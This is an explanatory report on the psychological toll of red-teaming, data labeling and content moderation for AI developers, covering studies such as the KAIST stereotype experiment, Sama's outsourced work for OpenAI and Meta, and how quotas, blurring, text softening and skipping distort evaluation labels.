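Anthropic's first large red-teaming study was more reassuring, and its designers thought reviewing was the riskier job. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack the company's models. The attacks produced almost 39,000 conversations, and three reviewers judged each conversation in a sample of 1,000.

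The researchers took advice from professionals who had managed workers exposed to harmful content. The researchers warned participants about what they might see. Red-teamers had no required topics and were told to stay within their own tolerance for risk. The researchers also recommended breaks, walks, personal time limits and switching to less harmful tasks. Reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it, and could talk to the researchers and each other in a chat channel.

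Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic called reviewing the "potentially higher risk task" and were particularly worried that reviewers would read harmful conversations they had no part in writing. The argument from interactional labor is almost the reverse. Pendse and colleagues treat authorship as an extra burden, while Ganguli's team apparently thought it gave workers control. Both could be right, since choosing the topic may make the material less shocking but also make the person feel more responsible for it.

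The advisers also recommended paying for time rather than output, because quotas add to stress. Anthropic did this for reviewers, who got at least $20 an hour. But it paid most of the red-teamers, the 307 recruited through Mechanical Turk, between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some reused a simple template to produce many insults quickly, and Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low quality. So paying by the piece can make a test worse even if it doesn't upset anyone.

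The paper's appendix reports a well-being survey of the reviewers. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), their average ratings were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 0.24 for afraid. They averaged higher for attentive (1.73) and active (1.33), and some wrote that the tasks were fun. These figures come from 49 voluntary responses by a pool of 15 people. The average can also be low even if a few experiences were bad. If upset had been rated 4 in four of the responses and 0 in the rest, the average would have been 0.33.

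Ganguli and colleagues give no ratings for the red-teamers, saying only that surveys and informal feedback showed they enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and anyone could stop after a set, so people who disliked the work probably did little of it. Still, the result fits the low rate of complaints in Google DeepMind's surveys of people who tried to provoke a chatbot. Some people can do this work without much immediate distress, at least when it involves short text conversations on topics they choose.

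Letting workers choose their own subjects may have left some harms less thoroughly measured. Child abuse and self-harm were among the less common subjects in the sample. The workers may have avoided them, but they may also have found it easier to think of ways to get a model to insult someone.

### An experiment with people who face a stereotype

The best measurements of how red-teaming affects people come from an experiment at the South Korean university KAIST, reported in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities and call them the derogatory name *jibangdae*. Their graduates can face discrimination in hiring, dating and marriage.

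Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express stereotypes about people like them. One stopped ten minutes early. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. They filled in the same questionnaires immediately before and after the task, then had a break with a breathing exercise, followed by an interview and a debriefing.

| Measure | Change | Effect size (d) | p-value |
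|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The last two effect sizes follow from the published test statistics. Here, d is the average change divided by the spread of changes between people. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people became more distressed. Even a small increase in distress can produce a large d if it is consistent across people.

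Collective self-esteem is how much people value a group they belong to and how much they think others value it. Kim and colleagues emphasize that it fell while individual self-esteem held steady, and suggest that participants may have found ways to protect their view of themselves. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The researchers tested about ten outcomes, counting the parts of the collective scale, so a result as marginal as p = 0.049 could easily be chance. Individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and with 20 people the experiment could have missed a moderate fall. The evidence that distress and negative emotions increased is much stronger.

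Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the discriminatory replies without arguing. Others felt ashamed, drained or pessimistic about their future. Several participants treated the chatbot as the voice of society because it had learned from so much human writing. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

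Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many were proud of their skill, felt they were protecting others from biased AI, or became more willing to question chatbots' answers. One of the five participants with worrying reactions felt both hurt by the replies and proud of completing the attack. So asking red-teamers whether they enjoyed the work, or would do it again, is a poor way to find out whether it hurt them.

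#### Writing the prompts or reading the replies?

A few of the interviews suggest that writing the prompts was distressing in itself. One participant's attacks all failed, but they still felt ashamed of using personal experiences to try to persuade the chatbot that *jibangdae* students were inferior. Another felt guilty about inventing experiences and writing prompts that conflicted with their values. A third felt relieved and comforted when the chatbot refused. Someone who only read the replies would not have the first two experiences, but might have the third.

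The questionnaires can't separate these effects, because the experiment had no control group. The distress could have come from writing prompts, reading insults, thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes, or struggling with a hard task. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who felt more frustrated had larger increases in negative emotions. Kim and colleagues had warned everyone that the material might be offensive, which may have led some to expect distress and report it.

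The selection of participants could have biased the results in either direction. The researchers asked applicants about bad experiences with the stereotype in order to choose people with relevant knowledge, who may be easier to upset. But they turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, who might have reacted worst. Researchers trained in counseling psychology supervised all 20 participants, who would get full pay even if they stopped. Few commercial red-teamers are likely to have comparable care.

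Kim and colleagues also did no long-term follow-up. They gave participants contact details for free counseling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress. Gillespie and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a lack of reports. When nobody used the on-call therapists at the DEFCON red-teaming event, the organizers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but people may avoid help because of stigma or because they don't recognize that they need it. We therefore don't know whether the distress after the KAIST task faded within an hour or returned later, such as when a participant next applied for a job.

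A better experiment would randomly assign some people to red-team a chatbot and others to read the resulting conversations, and follow both groups for several months. If the red-teamers had more guilt or longer-lasting distress, that would be good evidence that interactional labor causes harm that reviewing does not. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which simulated red-teaming without human participants, asserts that people who review the output of automated red-teaming face similar exposure to manual red-teamers. The two groups may read similar material, but only an experiment like the one described here could show whether they suffer the same harm.

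### What insiders notice and what it costs them

The experiment matters for measurement because people who face a stereotype may recognize bias that outsiders miss. Participants objected to replies that treated discrimination as unavoidable and advised graduates to overcome it through their own efforts. Another annotator might find such advice sensible or even kind. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Their own experiment included no outsiders, so it can't show that insiders found more bias or wrote better attacks.

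If insiders do see more, the people best able to find some harms may also be harmed most by looking for them. One red-teamer in *AURA* wanted diverse teams but worried about the long-term effect of repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group. A developer could use only outsiders, but would then probably miss subtle bias. Screening has a similar problem. The seven rejected applicants may have included some with the most direct experience of discrimination, although rejecting them was reasonable because the task could have worsened their symptoms.

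Distress might also affect how well people test. Pendse and colleagues point to research linking persistent, uncontrollable stress with lower creativity, and suggest that healthier red-teamers might find more flaws. This is plausible but untested. Most of the KAIST participants became more skillful after their first success even though distress rose overall, but 45 minutes is too short to show the effect of months of stress.

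The effect on labels may be easier to miss. Some participants struggled when a chatbot supported a stereotype with statistics or a confident argument. Many tried to put their discomfort aside and marked such replies as safe. Others briefly wondered whether the stereotypes were true. If people become more accepting of a stereotype as they read, they may judge later replies more leniently, and the model would appear to improve during the session. Kim and colleagues didn't test for this, but a study could do so by repeating some early replies at the end of the session, without telling participants, and comparing the ratings.

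## How does outsourcing affect who is harmed and what the labels are worth?

Many people who label disturbing material for AI developers work for a vendor, often in a low-wage country, unlike the closely supervised participants in the KAIST experiment. Outsourcing moves much of the exposure to workers with little pay and poor access to care, and as a result the developer knows little about how those workers produced the labels. Research on annotation in general suggests that haste, fatigue and vague instructions make labels worse, though it doesn't isolate the effect on labels for harmful content.

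### What passes between developer, vendor and worker

A developer typically supplies the material, the definitions and a price. The vendor hires, trains, supervises and pays the workers. It also usually sets their quotas, although the price and deadline limit how low it can set them. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), which draws on interviews with annotators and industry experts, describes a typical day. Annotators study the guidelines and work toward a daily target, and a quality analyst checks their work before they go home. Companies commonly raised the target as soon as most annotators could reach it. All the annotators interviewed said they were not paid for extra hours.

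If the vendor pays for counseling out of its fee, it loses money and an hour of labeling with each session. A developer could fix this by paying for counseling time separately.

Distressed workers will normally tell a team leader or the vendor's counselor. The vendor has little reason to tell the client, because the client may switch to another vendor. Sama, an American outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, faced allegations that its workers had to view private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people in bathrooms and having sex. Meta then paused the work and ended the contract in 2026, and Sama laid off more than 1,000 people with six days' notice, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026). The allegations were mainly about users' privacy, but other vendors could conclude that bad publicity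 may lose them a client.

The developer receives a set of labels and some measure of their quality. Sama, for instance, promised that clients would accept 98% of the work in the first batch. An acceptance rate shows whether the client was satisfied with the labels, but not how long the annotators had been reading or whether they understood the instructions.

Sometimes even the vendor doesn't know a worker's total exposure, because the worker also labels data for other platforms. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, works from home for five platforms at 5 to 25 US cents per task, according to the AFP story *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025). If each platform limited her to two hours of disturbing material a day, she could still see ten hours of it.

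### Why developers use vendors

Developers have some good reasons to outsource this work, such as the need for people who speak many languages. Sama's moderators in Nairobi handled posts from across Africa, and few American technology companies have staff who could judge a threat or a slur in all the languages involved. Developers also increasingly want specialized knowledge. AFP found Outlier, a subsidiary of the labeling company Scale AI, offering $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology and the Malay language.

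Vendors can supply many people at short notice. CBS News reports that Sama employed over 3,000 people in Kenya. A developer that needs 600 hours of reading for one evaluation would struggle to hire and train staff for it, but a vendor can move people from another client's project. In principle, the vendor can also rotate workers between disturbing and harmless tasks and spread the cost of counselors over many contracts. Scale AI told AFP that its workers always get warnings about sensitive topics, can stop a task at any time, and have access to mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

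However, local knowledge can make the work harder to bear. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher, called Wabe in the article, who saw his friends' faces in the material he was moderating within a few weeks of joining Sama's moderation team. A moderator in another country might have labeled the same material less accurately but would not have known the people in it.

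Workers also don't always know what they are signing up for. James Oyange, a Nairobi moderator interviewed in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025), expected a customer service job at a call center. Sama's contract with Facebook began as data labeling in 2017, and within two years its Nairobi office was also moderating content, according to the *Financial Times* article *Kenya* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023). People who accept one kind of work and are then given another have not chosen their exposure in the way that Anthropic's early red-teamers did.

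### OpenAI's labeling project in Kenya

The best-known example of outsourced harm labeling is Sama's project for OpenAI. TIME magazine investigated it in January 2023, using hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* reproduces much of the story.

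From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide, torture and self-harm in graphic detail. Workers in Kenya labeled them, and OpenAI used the labels to build a toxic-content detector that later became part of ChatGPT. The workers' judgements shaped how the detector classified far more text than they could read, although the project was not a harm evaluation.

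All four workers told TIME that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. "That was torture," he said. His account is more evidence that text alone can leave intrusive images, although interviews with four people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't show how common such images were.

The workers and the companies disagreed about most of the working conditions.

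| | Workers' accounts and documents | Companies' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70, according to Sama |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74, according to Sama |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful | Licensed therapists available at any time, according to Sama |

The quota matters for the labels as well as the workers. A worker labeling passages for nine hours without breaks would have just over two minutes for each at a quota of 250, and almost eight at a quota of 70. Reading a 500-word passage takes about two minutes at an ordinary pace, so the higher quota would leave almost no time to decide which category it belonged to.

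The dispute over counseling is partly about what counts as available care. *Graphic Content And Exploitive Wages* (Ali, 2023) reports Sama's statement about licensed therapists. BigDATAwire adds that Sama listed counseling, meditation, prayer and nursing among its welfare services, and that two workers said managers had refused them individual sessions and offered only group ones. Workers also said that productivity demands made the sessions hard to attend. So Sama may well have employed the therapists while its productivity demands kept workers from seeing them.

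OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health. If so, OpenAI needed accurate labels but left the pace of the work to Sama, which had an interest in producing them cheaply.

Documents seen by the CBS program *60 Minutes* show that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker. By TIME's figures, the workers took home between 11% and 16% of that. Sama had to cover taxes, offices, managers, quality checks and counselors from the rest, and it said its wages were more than double the Kenyan minimum. But better pay would have cost OpenAI little. The contracts were worth about $200,000, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, which would buy about 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying every worker another $2 an hour would have added about $32,000.

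#### Why Sama stopped

Sama ended the project early. It told the workers in February 2022, eight months before the contract was due to finish, and delivered the last labels in March, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*. There are three accounts of why Sama did so.

TIME attributed Sama's decision to stop its work for OpenAI to the traumatic nature of the work. Sama said it stopped because of concerns about the content and legality of images it had begun collecting for OpenAI in a pilot project. Windows Central describes the images as including child sexual abuse, rape, bestiality and violent death, some of it illegal under American law. The Post Millennial quotes TIME's account that Sama delivered a batch of images and billed $787.50 for it. OpenAI told TIME that it had never intended to collect images of child abuse and that there had been a miscommunication. Sama's managers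 told workers that the reason was bad publicity from an earlier TIME investigation of the company's work for Facebook.

These accounts can all be partly true, but they have different implications for the hypothesis that harm to workers limits which AI harms get measured. Legal risk would have been a reason to stop even if the images had upset nobody. The earlier bad publicity was about the treatment of Facebook's moderators, so if Sama ended the project for fear of another such story, harm to workers contributed indirectly, through the risk to Sama's reputation. None of the accounts suggests that Sama measured its labelers' health and stopped because of the result.

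The effect on OpenAI's testing is even less certain. OpenAI had already received many of the text labels and went on to build its detector, though it presumably lost some labels and images that it wanted. The case is good evidence that concern about harmful material can stop a data project, but the reporting doesn't connect the cancellation to worse measurements or to any harm that OpenAI then failed to test for.

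In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating harmful content altogether, cutting around 200 jobs. The outsourcing company Cognizant had already left the business, as Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* notes. But the Nairobi work continued, because Meta moved it to Majorel, a company based in Luxembourg.

### Who is responsible for the injuries

The largest settlement over moderators' mental health came in the United States in 2020, when Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to end a class action led by Selena Scola, a former moderator who said the job had given her PTSD. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people who had moderated Facebook's content through vendors. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. An equal split would have been at most $5,200 per person before legal fees. Facebook also promised better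 access to counseling and changes to its viewing tools, but admitted no wrongdoing. The case ended without a verdict, so no court decided how many people the work had injured.

Meta has disputed that it was responsible for outsourced moderators in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over working conditions. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, his lawyers argued that Sama was Meta's agent because Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement during working hours. Motaung also asked the court to give outsourced moderators the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees.

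A larger group sued in March 2023, after Sama dismissed its moderators. They allege that the dismissals punished them for organizing and that Majorel told its recruiters to avoid former Sama staff, according to a timeline in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Meta replied that it did not employ the moderators and that a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that Facebook and Sama have defended their employment practices.

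The moderators won some early rulings. In June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya found that Facebook was their "true employer", according to Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). Foxglove is a British nonprofit that supports the claimants, and it describes the ruling more sweepingly than an interim order justifies. The judge also temporarily restored the moderators' jobs and told Meta to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care", according to *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling*.

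The practical results were more limited. Mediation failed, and in December 2023 a judge ruled that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay the moderators, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). In September 2024, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the case against Meta could go ahead in Kenya.

#### The diagnoses

More than 140 of Sama's moderators have been diagnosed with PTSD, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*. Shopifreaks links these moderators to the lawsuit, so they are claimants rather than a random sample. People with severe symptoms have more reason to sue, and a diagnosis strengthens a claim.

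Selection of this kind probably can't explain the whole figure. Sama declared about 260 moderators redundant in early 2023. If all 140 came from that group, at least 54% of it had PTSD, even if none of the others did. This is roughly ten times the rate clinical interviewers found in the small American sample. The Nairobi moderators may have had worse conditions, or the assessments may have used a looser standard. Symptoms could also have worsened after the dismissals, since many moderators had lost their income and several were left without work permits. The figures also leave out anyone who quit earlier. The diagnoses are therefore good evidence that many people at this site were seriously unwell, but they don't reliably indicate the rate of PTSD among moderators elsewhere.

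#### The position in late 2026

In April 2026, the Kenyan employment court ordered officials linked to Meta and Sama to appear for cross-examination about their sworn statements. By then the case combined Motaung's petition with that of 187 other former moderators. In one disputed statement, a Meta director said the company had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The order was procedural and did not find either company liable. The moderators want $1.6 billion, WTOP (2026) reports.

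Another 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company in August 2026 for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each. One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who didn't comply, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

In November, Sama told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama had also lost Meta's business that spring, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. A vendor in liquidation is much less likely to be able to pay the claimants a large award, so it matters more whether the court holds Meta responsible. Also in November, the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter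 regulation of outsourcing, arguing that the current system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while another company benefits from their work (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

Similar disputes exist in Europe. In Barcelona, the vendor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. The main unions agreed to the layoffs, but a small union, FIST, calls them retaliation and has asked a court to cancel them. More than half of those laid off had started legal action over pay differences based on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Whether or not the layoffs were retaliation, workers who believe they were will be less willing to report distress or to tell a manager that the guidelines make no sense.

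### What data workers report

Conditions like these also exist in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a joint study by the Communications Workers of America and the nonprofit TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Many big technology companies hire such workers through several layers of contractors.

Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and only 23% of the workers had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Of the workers, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated time felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation criteria.

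A union that campaigns for these workers ran the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also has no comparison group of staff employed directly by developers, so it can't show that outsourcing caused the problems. The employer may matter less than how little the industry values the work.

Reporting from Kenya describes much the same problems, with more disturbing material. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with about 800 members in 2025, told AFP that labelers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them. He said they received no mental health support.

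Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and then worked a second job, writing sexual messages to strangers as the human behind an AI companion. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he developed insomnia and PTSD and had trouble having sex. The second job required him to switch quickly between invented personas, much as a red-teamer does, so we can't tell from his case whether watching or role-playing did more harm. The association is campaigning for better pay and mental health care and an end to strict confidentiality agreements. Moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union in Nairobi in 2023.

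Some workers in the United States have sued Scale AI, alleging that it exposed them to traumatic content without adequate safeguards. They said they had to talk with a chatbot about, for example, how to commit suicide or poison someone. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases to AFP.

### How these conditions could lower label quality

In the clearest experiment on working conditions and accuracy, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly gave 307 annotators clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard for labeling images. With a standard, the annotator applies a general principle, such as a ban on driving at "excessive speed", whereas a rule gives a specific limit, such as 55 miles per hour. Every annotator earned £4.50, and some in each group could earn another £3 for accuracy.

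Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with the vague standard, and the bonus raised accuracy by 3%. Those with both clear rules and the bonus got about 87% of the labels right. They were also the slowest, at 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group, who had the vague standard and no bonus. A vendor that set its quota by the fastest group would demand about 1,400 images an hour, but the most accurate group could label only about 1,060.

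This suggests that quotas can penalize the people who do the best work, and that developers share the blame for poor labels because they often write the definitions. Clear rules take time to write, and a developer that never hears the annotators' questions may not realize that its rules are vague. But harmful content varies a great deal, and a rigid rule can lead to the wrong label in a case that nobody foresaw. Clear rules may therefore help less for a category such as encouragement of self-harm than they did in this experiment.

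Other research also suggests that time and pay affect label quality. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how to measure agreement between annotators, cites studies in which strict limits on viewing time reduced performance, and long sessions without breaks tired annotators and made their answers more variable. Flat payments per task reward speed over accuracy and give careful workers a very low effective wage. Bonuses can help, but *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) warns that workers may meet the bonus criteria in ways that make the labels worse.

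#### Errors that agreement doesn't reveal

A majority vote can easily repair some of the damage from haste. If three tired annotators make unrelated mistakes, the vote will remove most of those mistakes, but it doesn't help when all three take the same shortcut.

Suppose a chatbot gives 40 harmful replies out of 2,000, and 10 of the 40 open with a refusal before giving the harmful answer. Three annotators with plenty of time read every reply to the end and find all 40. If they instead have a high quota and learn to mark any reply that opens with a refusal as safe, all three miss the same 10, and the measured failure rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The labels still look excellent to the developer because the annotators agree perfectly.

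Penalties for disagreeing with the majority could create a similar bias. Suppose one of three annotators recognizes a subtle insult and thinks each of the other two has only a 30% chance of noticing it. She has a 49% chance of being outvoted if she marks the reply as harmful (0.7 × 0.7), but only a 9% chance if she marks it as safe (0.3 × 0.3). If she loses pay or access to work when she is outvoted, she has a strong reason to mark it as safe. Annotators would agree more often, but the evaluation would lose the judgements that people with relevant experience can add.

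This illustration doesn't measure what vendors do, but workers do have reason to fear having their labels rejected. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) notes that when clients reject crowdworkers' labels and withhold pay, the cause is often unclear instructions and a lack of useful feedback. An annotator who can't ask what a category means will probably guess what the client wants.

#### Turnover and secrecy

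Replacing workers also affects the labels. New annotators are often unsure of themselves, and their early labels may be inconsistent with later ones. Colleagues can train the replacements when a few people leave, but a developer that changes vendors may lose everyone with experience at once. None of the former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview or a job offer, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's timeline. If the new team interpreted Meta's rules differently, some changes in the number of posts marked as harmful would come from the change of staff.

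Confidentiality agreements probably make such problems harder to find. Developers have legitimate reasons for them, such as protecting users' data and keeping test prompts secret. But an overly broad agreement may discourage a worker from discussing a distressing item with a therapist, or from telling an outside researcher that the quota leaves no time to read. It may also keep annotators at different vendors from discovering that they apply the same definition differently.

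Vendors and developers could study much of this without exposing anyone to more material. Many already record how long each task takes and who did it. They could have specialists relabel a small sample and check whether errors rise late in a shift, near the end of a quota or after a change of vendor. The sample should include replies that every annotator marked as safe, since annotators who take the same shortcut could all miss the same harmful reply.

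## Which protections work, and how does each one alter the data?

Employers offer annotators and moderators many kinds of protection, but researchers have tested few of them properly. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent scientific studies that tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and little agreement on what to measure. Research on how protections affect the labels is even rarer. The best evidence on both well-being and labels comes from experiments that blur images or soften text.

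### Blurring and grayscale

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* describes Google's test of grayscale and blurred images with moderators working through its real review queues. The moderators reviewed normal images for two weeks, then either grayscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. They could switch back to the original when needed. Grayscale improved moderators' positive emotions, and they still caught the most violent images. Blurring irritated the moderators who used it. Neither change reduced negative emotions, and no comparison group kept working with normal images, so the benefit of grayscale could have come from people expecting it to help.

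*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six ways of displaying images, each with a different group of workers on Mechanical Turk. Every worker sorted three sexual, three gory and three safe images. Some workers saw images with a blur they couldn't remove. Others could reduce the blur with a slider, or reveal part of the image by clicking or hovering.

| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel "emotionally drained" by the work |
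|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower (not significant) | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower (not significant) | 51% |
| Strong blur, mouse over to reveal | 0.4 points higher (not significant) | 18% |

A strong blur that workers can't remove makes their labels unreliable, but one they can lift seems to affect the labels little. None of the displays changed workers' speed significantly. Workers who revealed images with the mouse expected to be less exhausted by the job than those with no blur, and workers with the slider had more positive emotions. But the groups didn't differ significantly in comfort or negative emotions. Workers had also seen only nine images when the exhaustion questions asked them to imagine doing the job, so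 the fall from 40% to 18% is in predicted rather than measured exhaustion.

Das and colleagues used fairly clear examples of each category. An annotator deciding whether an AI-generated picture shows a wound or a red scarf would probably need to lift the blur more often, losing much of its protection. Any errors caused by blurring would make the model look safer than it is if annotators mark unclear images as safe, or less safe if they mark them as harmful to be cautious. A developer could check this cheaply by recording whether the annotator lifted the blur and having someone else review a sample of the labels given without a clear view.

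More recent evidence is less encouraging. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, cite independent research in which blurring and grayscale did not reduce the harm of moderating images. This may be because people imagine what they can't see. A filter that makes footage look like a cartoon may work better, at least for video. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports one online experiment and two controlled studies of six techniques, in which this filter significantly reduced moderators' negative emotions. But because it makes footage look drawn, it would be a poor choice if the annotator also had to judge how realistic an AI-generated video was.

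#### Softening text

Blurring a chatbot's reply isn't useful, because the meaning is what upsets people. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to soften the meaning instead. They asked 80 people in South Korea to moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful, for an invented news site. A control group of 20 saw the original comments. A second group saw the comments with a gray box over the name of the group under attack. A third saw them after a language model had replaced the offensive expressions with milder ones. The last group saw comments with both changes and could click to see the original words.

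| Version of the comments | Average severity rating | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

Everyone felt much worse afterward, and the changes made no significant difference to mood or fatigue. Yet 75% of those who rated the softened wording agreed that it protected them. Some could guess the original insult but still found the milder version easier to bear, and one said that "imagining is just imagining." Either the benefit was too small for the questionnaires to detect, or people are poor judges of what protects them.

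Park and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or in the share of hateful comments that people deleted. But each group had only 20 members, and people varied widely in how many hateful comments they deleted, so the study could have missed a large effect. By my calculation from the published averages, hiding the target could plausibly have lowered the share deleted by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 11.

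All three altered versions got significantly lower severity ratings. An evaluation that records only whether a reply broke a rule might still be valid, but one that grades severity would make every model look less harmful. It would still be reasonably fair to compare two models if annotators read softened text from both, but not to compare this year's results from softened text with last year's results from the original text.

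Softening also tends to leave in place the subtle insults that human annotators are most useful for finding, because a machine has to recognize offensive words before it can replace them. It could also remove the thing being tested, since a few words can determine whether a reply encourages suicide or merely discusses it, and a paraphrase may change them. The softened wording also made the task take 44% longer. At that rate, the 600 hours of reading in the earlier example would become about 870, which would cost more and may cancel some of the protection.

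### Warnings and the right to skip

Warnings let people decide whether to do the work. Zevo Health's *Impact of content moderation work on cognitive and emotional wellbeing* reports that moderators felt better prepared when recruiters had given them detailed examples of the content. This company blog post is not strong evidence, but honest recruitment is worth having even if it prevents no illness, because people have a right to know what they are agreeing to.

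It is much less clear that a warning shown just before an item reduces its impact. *Beyond the blur*, a thesis about Instagram's warning screens, concludes that they have no empirical basis. McDonough and colleagues describe research in which people who expected a warning to help reported worse reactions to distressing material. The warning may not have caused this, since sensitive people are probably the most likely to want one.

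A warning affects the data mainly when people skip the item because of it. Letting people skip is humane and costs almost nothing, and people who can't skip may rush through the worst items or label them carelessly. But it can lead to selective skipping, the loss of labels when workers decline the worst items more often than the rest.

Suppose a chatbot produces 100 severe outputs and 900 milder ones. All of the severe outputs and 90 of the milder ones are harmful, so the true rate of harm is 190 in 1,000, or 19%. Workers then skip 40% of the severe outputs and 5% of the milder ones.

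| | Severe | Milder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Outputs that get a label | 60 | 855 | 915 |
| Harmful outputs that get a label | 60 | 85.5 | 145.5 |

The measured rate is 145.5 ÷ 915, or 15.9%. Severe outputs fall from 10% to 6.6% of those labeled, so the evaluation understates both how often the model fails and how badly.

Selective skipping also lowers the measured harm rate most for the worst models. Suppose a second, safer model produced 20 severe outputs and 980 milder ones, of which 98 were harmful. Its true rate would be 11.8%, and the same skipping would lower the measured rate only to 11.1%. The measured gap between the two models would then be 4.8 percentage points instead of the true 7.2. A developer might conclude that its new safety training had reduced the harm rate by a third less than it really had.

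#### Correcting for skipped items

If the developer knows how many outputs of each type went unlabeled, it can weight the remaining labels by the inverse of that type's response rate. Each severe label then counts as 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67 outputs, and each milder one as 900 ÷ 855, or 1.05. The weighted total is 100 + 90 = 190 harmful outputs in 1,000, which restores the true rate of 19%.

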